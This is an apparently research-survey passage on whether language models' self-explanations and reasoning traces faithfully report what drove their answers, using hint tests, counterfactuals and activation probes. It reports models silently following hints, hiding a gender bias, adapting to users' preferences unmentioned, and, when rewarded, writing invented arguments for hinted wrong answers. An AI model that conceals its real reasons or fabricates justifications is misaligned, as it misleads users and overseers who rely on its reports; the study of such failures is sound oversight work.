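NSG varied more by subject than by developer. Averaged over all models, it was 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse, and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent. A lender therefore could not infer from a model's average score that its explanations of loan decisions would be good. All the models date from 2025, so the ranking is more useful as an example of how to compare developers than as a guide to their current products.

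### When explanations mislead

About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, and the smallest models had the highest rates. The study describes these explanations as causing the predictors' mistakes, but it counts every case in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation, even if some would have been wrong without it. The share that caused mistakes may therefore be lower.

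For example, in one of the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that because the numbers were equal, it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. A reader would then expect it to continue whoever was in the way. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way on this question.

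Misleading explanations did not usually follow the pattern in the example, which suggests a model hiding a bias. On the income data, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make highly misleading explanations more common. On the breast cancer data, such explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that most of the unfaithfulness reflects difficulty describing how the model uses relevant but complicated factors.

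The models also stated how confident they were in each answer. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the stated confidence was high and 4.5 points when it was low. But the high-confidence answers themselves were correct less often than the low-confidence ones, at 57 per cent compared with 68 per cent.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if its writer knows nothing about the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer to the same case.

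| Family under test | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with an outsider's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped predictors more than other models' explanations did, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasised the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a second employee, who had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors got the model's answer right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

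The researchers take the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Mayne and colleagues note that a model may have gained this knowledge by learning facts about its own behaviour during training, rather than by observing its own reasoning.

In the same table, the outsiders' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though their writers had no access to the model. This suggests that most of what makes a self-explanation useful for prediction does not depend on self-knowledge. Different language models probably weigh many cases alike, so a guess based on what usually matters is often right.

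### Does the explanation contain enough information?

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out much of what determined the answer. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) therefore tests whether explanations are sufficient, meaning they contain enough information to account for the model's output.

SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency) tests a model's explanation on new inputs that the model itself writes. The model first gives an answer and an explanation. It then receives the explanation and writes other inputs to which the same explanation could apply. Finally, it answers those inputs, and the researchers compare the results with its original answer. Suppose a lender's model refuses an application and gives low income as the reason. It might then write ten other applications that fit this explanation. If it refuses only six of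 them, something besides low income must have mattered in the original case.

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on which other inputs the test considers. For example, if a model approves people with low incomes and no debts, low income might fully explain its refusals among applicants with large debts, but not among applicants in general. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the model's output varies among inputs that share an explanation. A claim that an explanation is sufficient must therefore state which inputs it covers.

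Letting the model choose the inputs should favour it, because it can choose cases that fit its own interpretation of the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that the explanations were generally insufficient even in "this favorable setting". The scores had little connection with the model's size or accuracy. However, the researchers could use the model's activations to predict which explanations would score highest and lowest.

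### Comparing explanations with internal states

Behavioural tests look only at a model's inputs and outputs. *Necessary or Sufficient?* alters the factors a model names and records whether the model's output changes, but acknowledges that the resulting scores do not recover the model's internal computations. Its scores for whether a factor was necessary also rose when the researchers altered the input more strongly, so the scores partly reflect how they chose to alter it.

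*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compares explanations with the model's activations instead. Some of the questions need two steps, such as naming the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then answer Sweden. After the model answers and explains its answer, another language model extracts the director's name from the explanation. The researchers then use Patchscopes, a method that describes activations in words, to look for that name in the activations produced while the model read the question. If the name appears, they count the explanation as faithful.

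The results below cover only questions that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Explanation names the correct intermediate step | Activations contain the correct step | Activations contain the step named in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

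All four models named the correct intermediate step more often than the researchers could find it in the activations. A model may have learned to connect *Persona* directly with Sweden, without first identifying Bergman. Its explanation would then correctly justify the answer but misdescribe how the model reached it. Patchscopes may also have missed some names, so the figures could underestimate faithfulness. But finding Bergman's name in the activations would not prove that the model used it.

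For tasks where models sort texts into categories, Bhan and colleagues used a test that comes closer to showing cause and effect. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for texts with and without a concept, such as business. They then subtracted this difference from the activations for a new text and measured how the probability of the model's answer changed. The faithfulness score is the share of concepts named in the explanation that had an effect, so an explanation scores 75 per cent if three of its four concepts did. On news articles that the models sorted correctly, average scores ranged from 54.6 per cent for Gemma 2 2B to 96.0 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. On legal documents, the three Gemma models scored between 53 and 59 per cent and Mistral scored 94.8 per cent.

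These four models are much smaller and older than the commercial models in the prediction study. Only the developers of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 can run the same test on those models, because it requires access to activations.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

Rejected applicants often want to know what they would have had to change to be accepted. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested whether models can answer this question about their own decisions. Each of their three small datasets contained every combination of values for two to four features. The income dataset, for example, had 1,920 cases, one for each pairing of 80 ages with 24 levels of education. Seven models first classified every case, so the researchers knew exactly where each model's answers changed.

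The researchers then asked the models to explain each answer with a counterfactual, an altered version of the case for which the model would have given the opposite answer. They gave the altered case to the same model in a new conversation. They called the counterfactual valid if the answer changed, and minimal if no smaller alteration would have changed it.

When the prompt asked only for a counterfactual, models almost always gave a valid one, but changed far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 produced a valid counterfactual every time, but when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, in 46 per cent of cases it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Such a counterfactual is as uninformative as telling an applicant that an income of €500,000 would have been enough.

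When prompted for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little to alter the outcome. On the income data, average validity fell from 97.1 to 36.3 per cent. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9 per cent of the counterfactuals were both valid and minimal. This error could do more harm than the first, because an applicant might reach the income the model gave and still not get the loan.

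Poor arithmetic does not explain the failures, since o3 correctly identified the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials of a separate test. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 reasoning traces by another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found no explicit attempt to predict its own answers. It often wrote as though the task were about a different model. Instructions to predict its own behaviour step by step raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. The researchers note that standard training does not reward models for predicting what they would do in another conversation.

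*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at making edits that changed their own decisions, whereas the earlier study had found no clear link between this skill and general ability. It also found that prompting can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. When the prompt guided models with a rationale, their edits were smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but less likely to change the decision.

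### How one explanation can pass two tests and fail two others

These results seem to conflict because the tests check different things about an explanation. Suppose the lender's model refuses only applicants who both earn less than €25,000 and owe more than €5,000. It refuses the applicant with €22,000 in income and €15,000 in debt, and its explanation is that the income was too low.

The explanation that income was decisive would help a predictor correctly predict approval for a similar applicant who earns €40,000 and also owes €15,000. The explanation would probably also pass NeuroFaith's test, because removing the concept of low income from the activations should make a refusal less likely.

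The explanation would fail the SCSuff test if the model wrote an alternative application with a low income and no debt, because the model would approve that application. If the model also wrote that an income of €24,000 would have been enough, the counterfactual would be invalid, because the model would still refuse the applicant at that income.

The explanation correctly identifies one factor but leaves out the debt and does not give the threshold. Many self-explanations may be accurate but incomplete in this way, which would explain why they improve prediction but do poorly on tests of sufficiency and counterfactuals. But each study used different models and tasks, and no study has applied all four tests to the same explanations.

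### When the model's answers vary

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, partly because the tests depend on repeatable outputs. The same prompt can produce different answers and different explanations. If a test runs each case only once, this variation may look like unfaithfulness. Even a small change to the prompt, such as removing a comma, can change the answer. Removing a supposedly important part of the input can also leave the answer unchanged, because the model relies on general knowledge instead. Some models still classify a review as positive or negative after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion.

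The objection applies in part to the prediction study, which recorded one answer per case. To measure how much random variation mattered, the researchers also ran two models repeatedly and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Random variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and about a seventh of Gemma's.

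In the study of self-generated counterfactuals, Mayne and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording. They wrote 50 versions of the income prompt for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of the model's invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50.

Another reply is that users need to predict how the system actually behaves, including its randomness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that explanations help people mainly by showing how a model will treat similar cases. A refused loan applicant wants to know whether a smaller loan or a higher income would lead to approval. If the lender's model would approve the same application on a second attempt, the applicant needs to know that too. A perfectly faithful explanation would mention this uncertainty, but the researchers never saw one that did. On this view, an explanation that presents a nearly random decision as a firm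 judgement is unfaithful and should score lower on a test.

Herrewijnen and colleagues regard prediction tests as based on faithfulness and plausibility, so they do not discuss them separately. They would prefer that people evaluate self-explanations as arguments, and that researchers test whether the explanations help people act well. They still think faithfulness matters, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

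In this study, an explanation could help predict a model's answers even if it named the wrong feature, because the similar cases came from real records, in which some features tend to change together. For example, if people with less education also tend to have lower-paid occupations, an explanation that names education could help predict a model that relies only on occupation. Such an explanation may be good enough for an applicant who wants to know what to expect, but not for a regulator investigating whether a lender used a forbidden factor.

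### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

If prediction is a reasonable test of an explanation, developers can also use it as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with reasoning traces in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added cues to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. A second model read the resulting trace and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was right, training reinforced the trace. If it was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace to state the cue's influence, and training favoured the new version over the original. This discouraged the model from leaving the cue out of its trace, but not from following it.

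The method raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of cues by 35 points. The score is higher when the model catches cues that changed the answer and avoids flagging cues that did not. Hase and Potts tested the models with six cues from training and six new ones. Telling the model how the test worked, or having it reason longer, helped less than training did.

The improvement did not extend to cues that argued against an answer: a model that had learned to report the influence of a professor's support did not get better at reporting the influence of a professor's objection. In a separate experiment, Hase and Potts trained models on a wide range of related questions instead of cues, and prediction accuracy rose by only 2 points. They had chosen questions on which the two models disagreed, which made prediction harder. Even so, the contrast suggests that teaching a model to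 report one known kind of influence is much easier than teaching it to explain itself well in general.

*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) found a similar gap. Zhao and Daumé measured how consistent explanations were with the model's predictions, then trained models to prefer more consistent explanations. Consistency rose by 43 to 292 per cent, but faithfulness rose by at most 9.7 per cent.

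Other methods give the model information about its own behaviour. Sun describes two that begin with feature attributions. One passes the words that most influenced the prediction through an extra network layer while the model learns to write explanations. The other needs no training, and steers the model towards agreements and conflicts in the evidence that affected its confidence. Explanations from both methods did better on tests of faithfulness, and human readers generally rated them as more helpful and less repetitive. Bhan and colleagues adjusted the model's activations in a direction associated with faithful explanations, which made 8 to 11 per cent of unfaithful explanations faithful. That figure does not account for any faithful explanations that the adjustment made unfaithful.

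All these methods depend on some substitute for the model's real reasons, so a model could learn to satisfy the substitute without becoming more faithful. To examine this risk, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, had three small open models write several reasoning traces for each question. They used one test to pick out the most and least faithful traces, trained the model towards the more faithful ones, and then applied other tests not used in training.

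Four of the tests alter the trace and measure the effect on the answer. Training a model on one of these tests improved its score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Some tests conflicted, however. A model does well on one test if its answer changes after a mistake is inserted into the trace, and on another if its answer stays the same after the trace is reworded. Training on the mistake test lowered scores on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because the models had become more sensitive to any change.

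Another test removes from the model itself the knowledge behind a step of the trace, then checks whether the answer changes. Gains from training on this test carried over more reliably, improving the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, not counting one training run that Sun and colleagues excluded. They do not claim that any of the tests is valid, because they too have no true record of the model's reasons. A developer that trains its models on one test would therefore need to report results on others. A regulator that published its only test in advance could not tell whether a higher score meant more faithful explanations.

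## Do reasoning traces show what produced the answer?

A reasoning trace, unlike an explanation written afterwards, can influence the answer. Suppose that before refusing the application, the lender's model writes that the applicant earns €22,000 and owes €15,000, that the debts equal 68 per cent of a year's income, and that this is too much for another loan. If the trace is faithful, those sentences show how the model arrived at the refusal.

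### Why a trace can be more faithful, and why it need not be

A language model computes each piece of text from all the text before it. When the lender's model writes "refuse", its input includes the trace as well as the application, so it can use the figure of 68 per cent without calculating it again. If a problem is too long to solve in one pass, a model may be unable to reach the right answer without writing out its steps.

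Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether answers depend on traces by inserting sentences into the traces of three open-weight models, meaning models whose developers publish the files needed to run them. Each of the 50 questions asked for a list and had one item that almost always appeared, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For that question, the inserted sentence ruled Einstein out for a reason that was either absurd (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Across all the questions, the share of answers with the expected item fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of reason.

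The researchers also asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the inserted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of cases when it was absurd, and in 14 to 71 per cent when it was plausible. Otherwise they gave unrelated reasons, such as Einstein overshadowing other scientists. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked this question in all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the model still named the item, so the true rates may be higher, especially for DeepSeek-R1. Even so, someone who read only the later explanation would often have missed a reason that was visible in the trace.

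The experiment shows that a trace can change an answer, but not that an ordinary trace contains everything that affected the answer. The lender's model still has the application in its input when it writes its decision, so information in the application can affect the decision without appearing in the trace. If the file contains a note that the branch manager recommends refusal, the note could change the decision even if only the debts appear in the trace. The model's activations might also make refusal likely before the trace begins, in which case the trace would be an argument for that conclusion.

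*Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* suggests two reasons why traces leave such things out. First, training could teach models to omit them. Second, sentences in a trace generally help the model complete its task, and a sentence about the manager's note might not help.

### How the hint test works

Researchers cannot list everything that influenced an ordinary answer, so they add an influence of their own and check whether the trace mentions it. The test has four steps:

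1. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example A.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. They keep only the cases in which the answer moves to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of the traces in those cases admit using the hint. Another language model usually does the reading.

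Suppose researchers ask a model 1,000 four-option questions with and without a hint. With the hint, 700 answers stay the same, 200 change to the hinted option and 100 change to another option. If 60 of the 200 traces for answers that changed to the hinted option mention using the hint, the score is 30 per cent. The other 800 traces don't count, because a trace need not mention a hint that did not change the answer.

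The 100 other changes show that the model sometimes switches answers for reasons unrelated to the hint. About 50 went to each unhinted option, so perhaps 50 of the 200 moves to the hinted option were also chance. If none of those 50 traces mentioned the hint, the traces mentioned its use in 60 of the 150 cases where it mattered, which raises the score to 40 per cent.

### The first results

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added misleading features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers or an opinion from a supposed authority. These features changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning did not mention the features.

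In 2025, Anthropic applied the test to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some hints were neutral, such as a professor's opinion or a label that contained the answer. Others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. For the unauthorised-access hints, the figures were 41 and 19 per cent respectively. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

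Anthropic also trained Claude on hard mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model that relied more on its trace would include more of its reasoning in it. Scores rose at first but levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

### Twelve open-weight models and three ways of judging them

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Excluding one kind of hint that only reordered the options, the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the trace as acknowledging reliance on the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two models with 32 billion parameters,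 the numbers that training adjusts, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 per cent.

In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the 39 per cent it scored in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of the model may have changed, and the judges applied different criteria. The choice of judge alone can change the score substantially. When researchers had two Claude models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, the older one gave a score close to Anthropic's and the newer one gave a much higher score.

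Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, examined this problem by scoring the same 10,276 cases for faithfulness in three ways. Searching the traces for phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a score of 74.4 per cent. Having a panel of three language models review the traces that the search had not matched raised the score to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to check whether the answer depended on the hint, gave 69.7 per cent. The table compares the last two methods for each kind of hint.

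| Hint | Cases | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor believes the answer is C | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model itself chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A hidden label gives C as the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained C by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

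The largest gap is in the professor cases. A trace might mention that a professor favours C and then justify C from the facts of the question. The search accepts such a trace because it mentions the professor, but a stricter judge may reject it because the argument does not openly rely on the professor's opinion. In 883 of the professor cases, the search and panel accepted a trace that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and the reverse happened only twice.

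The choice of method also changes which model ranks first. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first when judged by the search and panel, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4, at 68.3 per cent. A developer could therefore move up a ranking by changing the judge, without changing its model.

### Newer commercial models

Like Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for several of its 2025 models that recent models follow hints too rarely for the test to be useful. Later results show that this was overstated. In 2026, researchers repeated the 2025 test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, and all of them still changed some answers to match incorrect hints. The newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones.

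All thirty models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because models can reach the right answer without using the hint. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model first got the question wrong, and the model may get it right on a second try anyway. When the researchers removed the questions that a model ever answered correctly without a hint, the gap fell to 19 points. Young used only incorrect hints, so the scores in that study may be higher than they would be with correct ones.

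Mehta (2026) reports a much lower figure in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, which covers 11 models and 9,154 trials. In the main experiment, models told only to think step by step mentioned the hint in 20.7 per cent of trials. Rates ranged from 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 57.1 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, although the study included only 57 trials of the Qwen model. When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4 per cent of trials. Mehta concludes that the models deliberately left the hints out.

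The 20.7 per cent is not comparable with Anthropic's or Young's scores because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one such trial, a label gave "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the label. Mehta counts this as a failure to report the hint, but the label had no visible effect on the answer, so the reasoning could be faithful without mentioning it.

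Mehta's outcome counts allow a closer comparison. The model chose the hinted option in 1,281 trials and mentioned the hint in 899 of them, or 70 per cent. That figure is too high for a fair comparison because in about a third of the trials the model was explicitly told to report hints. Its answers to the follow-up question are also weak evidence that it deliberately left hints out, since, as Mehta acknowledges, a model may say it noticed a hint simply because the question suggests there was one.

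### Preferences in emails and files

Exam questions rarely include a note that gives away the answer, and a refused applicant is more likely to worry about everyday influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) test such influences with FACE-Eval. In one scenario, the model receives a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence that the user is liberal or conservative. The evidence is either a plain summary or raw material such as emails or browsing history, and it arrives either in the user's message or through a tool, such as a file lookup.

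FACE-Eval tests whether the trace records a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the preference. In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, 50 take the user's side, and 30 of those 50 traces record the decision. The model adapted openly in 30 cases and silently in 20, so its rate of silent adaptation is 20 per cent of all answers.

Gema and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on 5,000 prompts with a preference and 100 without. On every model, silent adaptation was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. It was also more common when the preference came from raw material than from a summary in 28 of 30 comparisons. Raw material is harder to interpret, which explains at most part of the difference. Among texts that models rated equally clear, traces still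 recorded the decision about 13 to 14 percentage points less often when the preference came from raw material.

This matters for a lender because a model that handles real applications would probably retrieve most of its information from files. However, each scenario has only two sides, so some answers will match the user's preference by coincidence. The researchers reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by keeping only cases in which the model took no firm position without the evidence. When a match is coincidental, a trace that leaves out the preference is not unfaithful.

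The researchers also checked whether reading the trace helps to catch such cases. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rated how far each answer seemed to have been adapted to a preference. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trace added at most 0.02 to its score when the preference was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the preference came through a tool. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the traces, 0.02 to 0.03.

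### Telling models to disclose what influenced them

Telling models to report such influences can make them do so more often, but it can also cause false reports and worse answers. In Mehta's main experiment, telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference, while telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate of mentions from 20.7 to 100 per cent. With the same instruction, models also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of trials that contained none. In another experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and raised the share of answers that followed the hint from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent.

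Mehta's figures for how often hints were reported may be inflated, because the software counted any response containing words such as "hint" or "notice" and so could have counted "I notice no hints" as a report. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on this software, but Mehta did not match the questions across conditions, so harder questions may account for some of the fall.

Gema and colleagues tried a milder instruction, which told models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tools and user messages on seven of the 15 models and widened it on four. On four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently adapted to the user's message more often, which doesn't help anyone who relies on the trace.

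### Silence and false reasons

A trace that fails the hint test may give a false reason, or it may give true reasons and leave one out. Anthropic found clear examples of false reasons when it trained models with rewards for choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hints in over 99 per cent of cases, but in most of the test settings their traces disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time. Instead, the traces often contained invented arguments for the wrong answer. In one example, a question asks what increases the risk of cancer, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long case against fish that would mislead a reader about both cancer and how the model chose its answer.

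Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that many other failures are only omissions, because any account short enough to read has to leave out most of a model's very large number of operations. They first repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the relevant traces failed in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the failed traces. One replaced the trace with three dots to see whether the answer changed. By this test, more than 20 per cent of the failed traces mattered to the answer in many settings, and as many as 60 per cent in one. The other test removed the knowledge behind each step from the model, as Sun, Wang and colleagues also did. For one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the testable traces passed.

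A trace can affect the answer and still omit the hint, so these results are consistent with the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava also used causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's influence through the trace from any influence that bypasses it. Some traces that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its effect. In the loan example, the manager's note might lead the model to describe the debts more harshly, and that description might lead to the refusal. The trace would be a cause of the refusal, but the applicant would not learn why the model judged the debts so severely. If the applicant paid off some of the debt and the note stayed in the file, the model might refuse again.

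Zaman and Srivastava tested whether models omit hints only for lack of space. They generated 128 traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several traces would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance approached 90 per cent with 16 traces from Google's Gemma 3 4B, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. For hidden labels and visual marks, extra traces made little difference. The researchers see the rise with extra traces as a sign that traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

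However, the chance of at least one mention rises with the number of traces. If each trace independently had a 10 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 81 per cent of the time. The result shows that Gemma's traces can mention the professor's influence, but if an applicant received a single trace, it would usually not do so.

The difficulty of the task also matters. Anthropic noted that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a trace, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing its real reasoning. *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* supports this with results from 11 models, which often followed simple hints without acknowledging them but did so only at close to the baseline rate when using the hint required a calculation. In a loan decision, a model may need written steps to calculate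 monthly repayments, but not to follow a manager's note.

### What developers let users see

Most of these results concern full traces, which many users never receive. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compares what seven developers showed in March 2026. The table separates the developers' own apps from their APIs, the connections that other companies' software uses. A lender that built its own system would use the API.

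| Developer | Example | Through the API | In the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Gemini 3 | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Full trace | Summary |
| xAI | Grok 3 and 4 | Nothing readable | Summary |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 and 3.5 | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Magistral | Full trace | Full trace |

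The entry for Anthropic's API no longer matches the company's developer guide, and newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 return only summaries of their reasoning.

A hint test on a summary measures both whether the trace mentioned the hint and whether the summary kept the mention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for each of two developers' models, 80 per cent of traces include an admission of using a hint. The first developer publishes full traces, so its model scores 80 per cent. The second publishes summaries that drop half of the admissions, so its model scores 40 per cent. A summary could also raise the score by turning a passing mention of the professor into a clear statement that the model relied on the professor.

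This affects the comparison of thirty models, where the researchers had to judge the newest Claude models and all the OpenAI and Google models by their summaries. The GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, while the open-weight models, which show their full traces, mentioned them most often. The difference could come from the models, the summaries or both. For the same reason, if a new Claude model scored lower than an old one, that would not prove that its traces had become less faithful.

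Users who can't see the trace have only the answer and any explanation that comes with it, which may contain much less information. In *Lie to Me*, Young searched traces and final answers separately for words connected with the hint. On average, about 87.5 per cent of traces contained such words, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young calls this suppression, although an answer may also omit the hint because it omits most of the reasoning. Either way, a lender that passed on only such a model's final answer would be withholding the trace, which is the part most likely to mention the manager's note.

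Outside researchers need the full trace to measure how much a summary leaves out, so Hao and colleagues excluded commercial models with hidden traces from their experiment. The developers of those models have both the trace and the summary, so they could run the same hint test on each and publish the two scores.

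## Can a model's internal states be translated into words?

Self-explanations and reasoning traces can both leave out something that influenced the answer, such as the branch manager's note in a loan file. But the model computes its answer from its activations, so the note can affect the decision only by changing them. Researchers therefore try to describe the activations themselves.

A model's activations can contain information that the model does not report well when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to identify the ages of bloggers, the periods of old books, and the native languages of people who had written essays in English. Under almost every wording of the questions, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the documents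 themselves. The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that Anthropic introduced in May 2026.

A lender's model might similarly detect from an applicant's writing that English is not their first language, and never mention it. A regulator investigating discrimination would want to know this, although it would not prove the model used the information. The gap may be smaller in more capable models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when working from the documents alone.

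### Labelled neurons and activation oracles

Early attempts to put activations into words labelled each part of a network. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) traces the automated version to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had a language model label individual neurons in GPT-2, an older model. A neuron is one of the numbers that make up an activation. The labelling model read the passages in which a neuron was most active and described what they had in common. The researchers then tested whether the label predicted where the neuron would be active in other text.

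A label can predict a neuron's activity well on the test passages and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to debt, but every test passage about debt is a loan application. The label "loan applications" will then predict the neuron's activity well on those passages, but it will wrongly predict that the neuron stays inactive on a news story about government debt.

Many researchers also believed that a single neuron helps represent several concepts, so they turned to sparse autoencoders. These split an activation into a few patterns from a large learned collection. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are different from the input features of a loan model. Training does not require the patterns to make sense to people, so a person or a language model has to label them afterwards.

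An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they instruct a chatbot to discuss a paradox in quantum mechanics, take an activation from the conversation, and train the oracle to answer a question about the chatbot's behaviour from that activation. An auditor could then ask the oracle whether the activations of a lender's model reflected the manager's note.

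An oracle can guess its answer from the question itself. Anthropic researchers trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by as much as 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle did barely better than chance (0.55, against 0.5) at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B. The oracle also made up answers to arithmetic problems.

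### How a natural language autoencoder works

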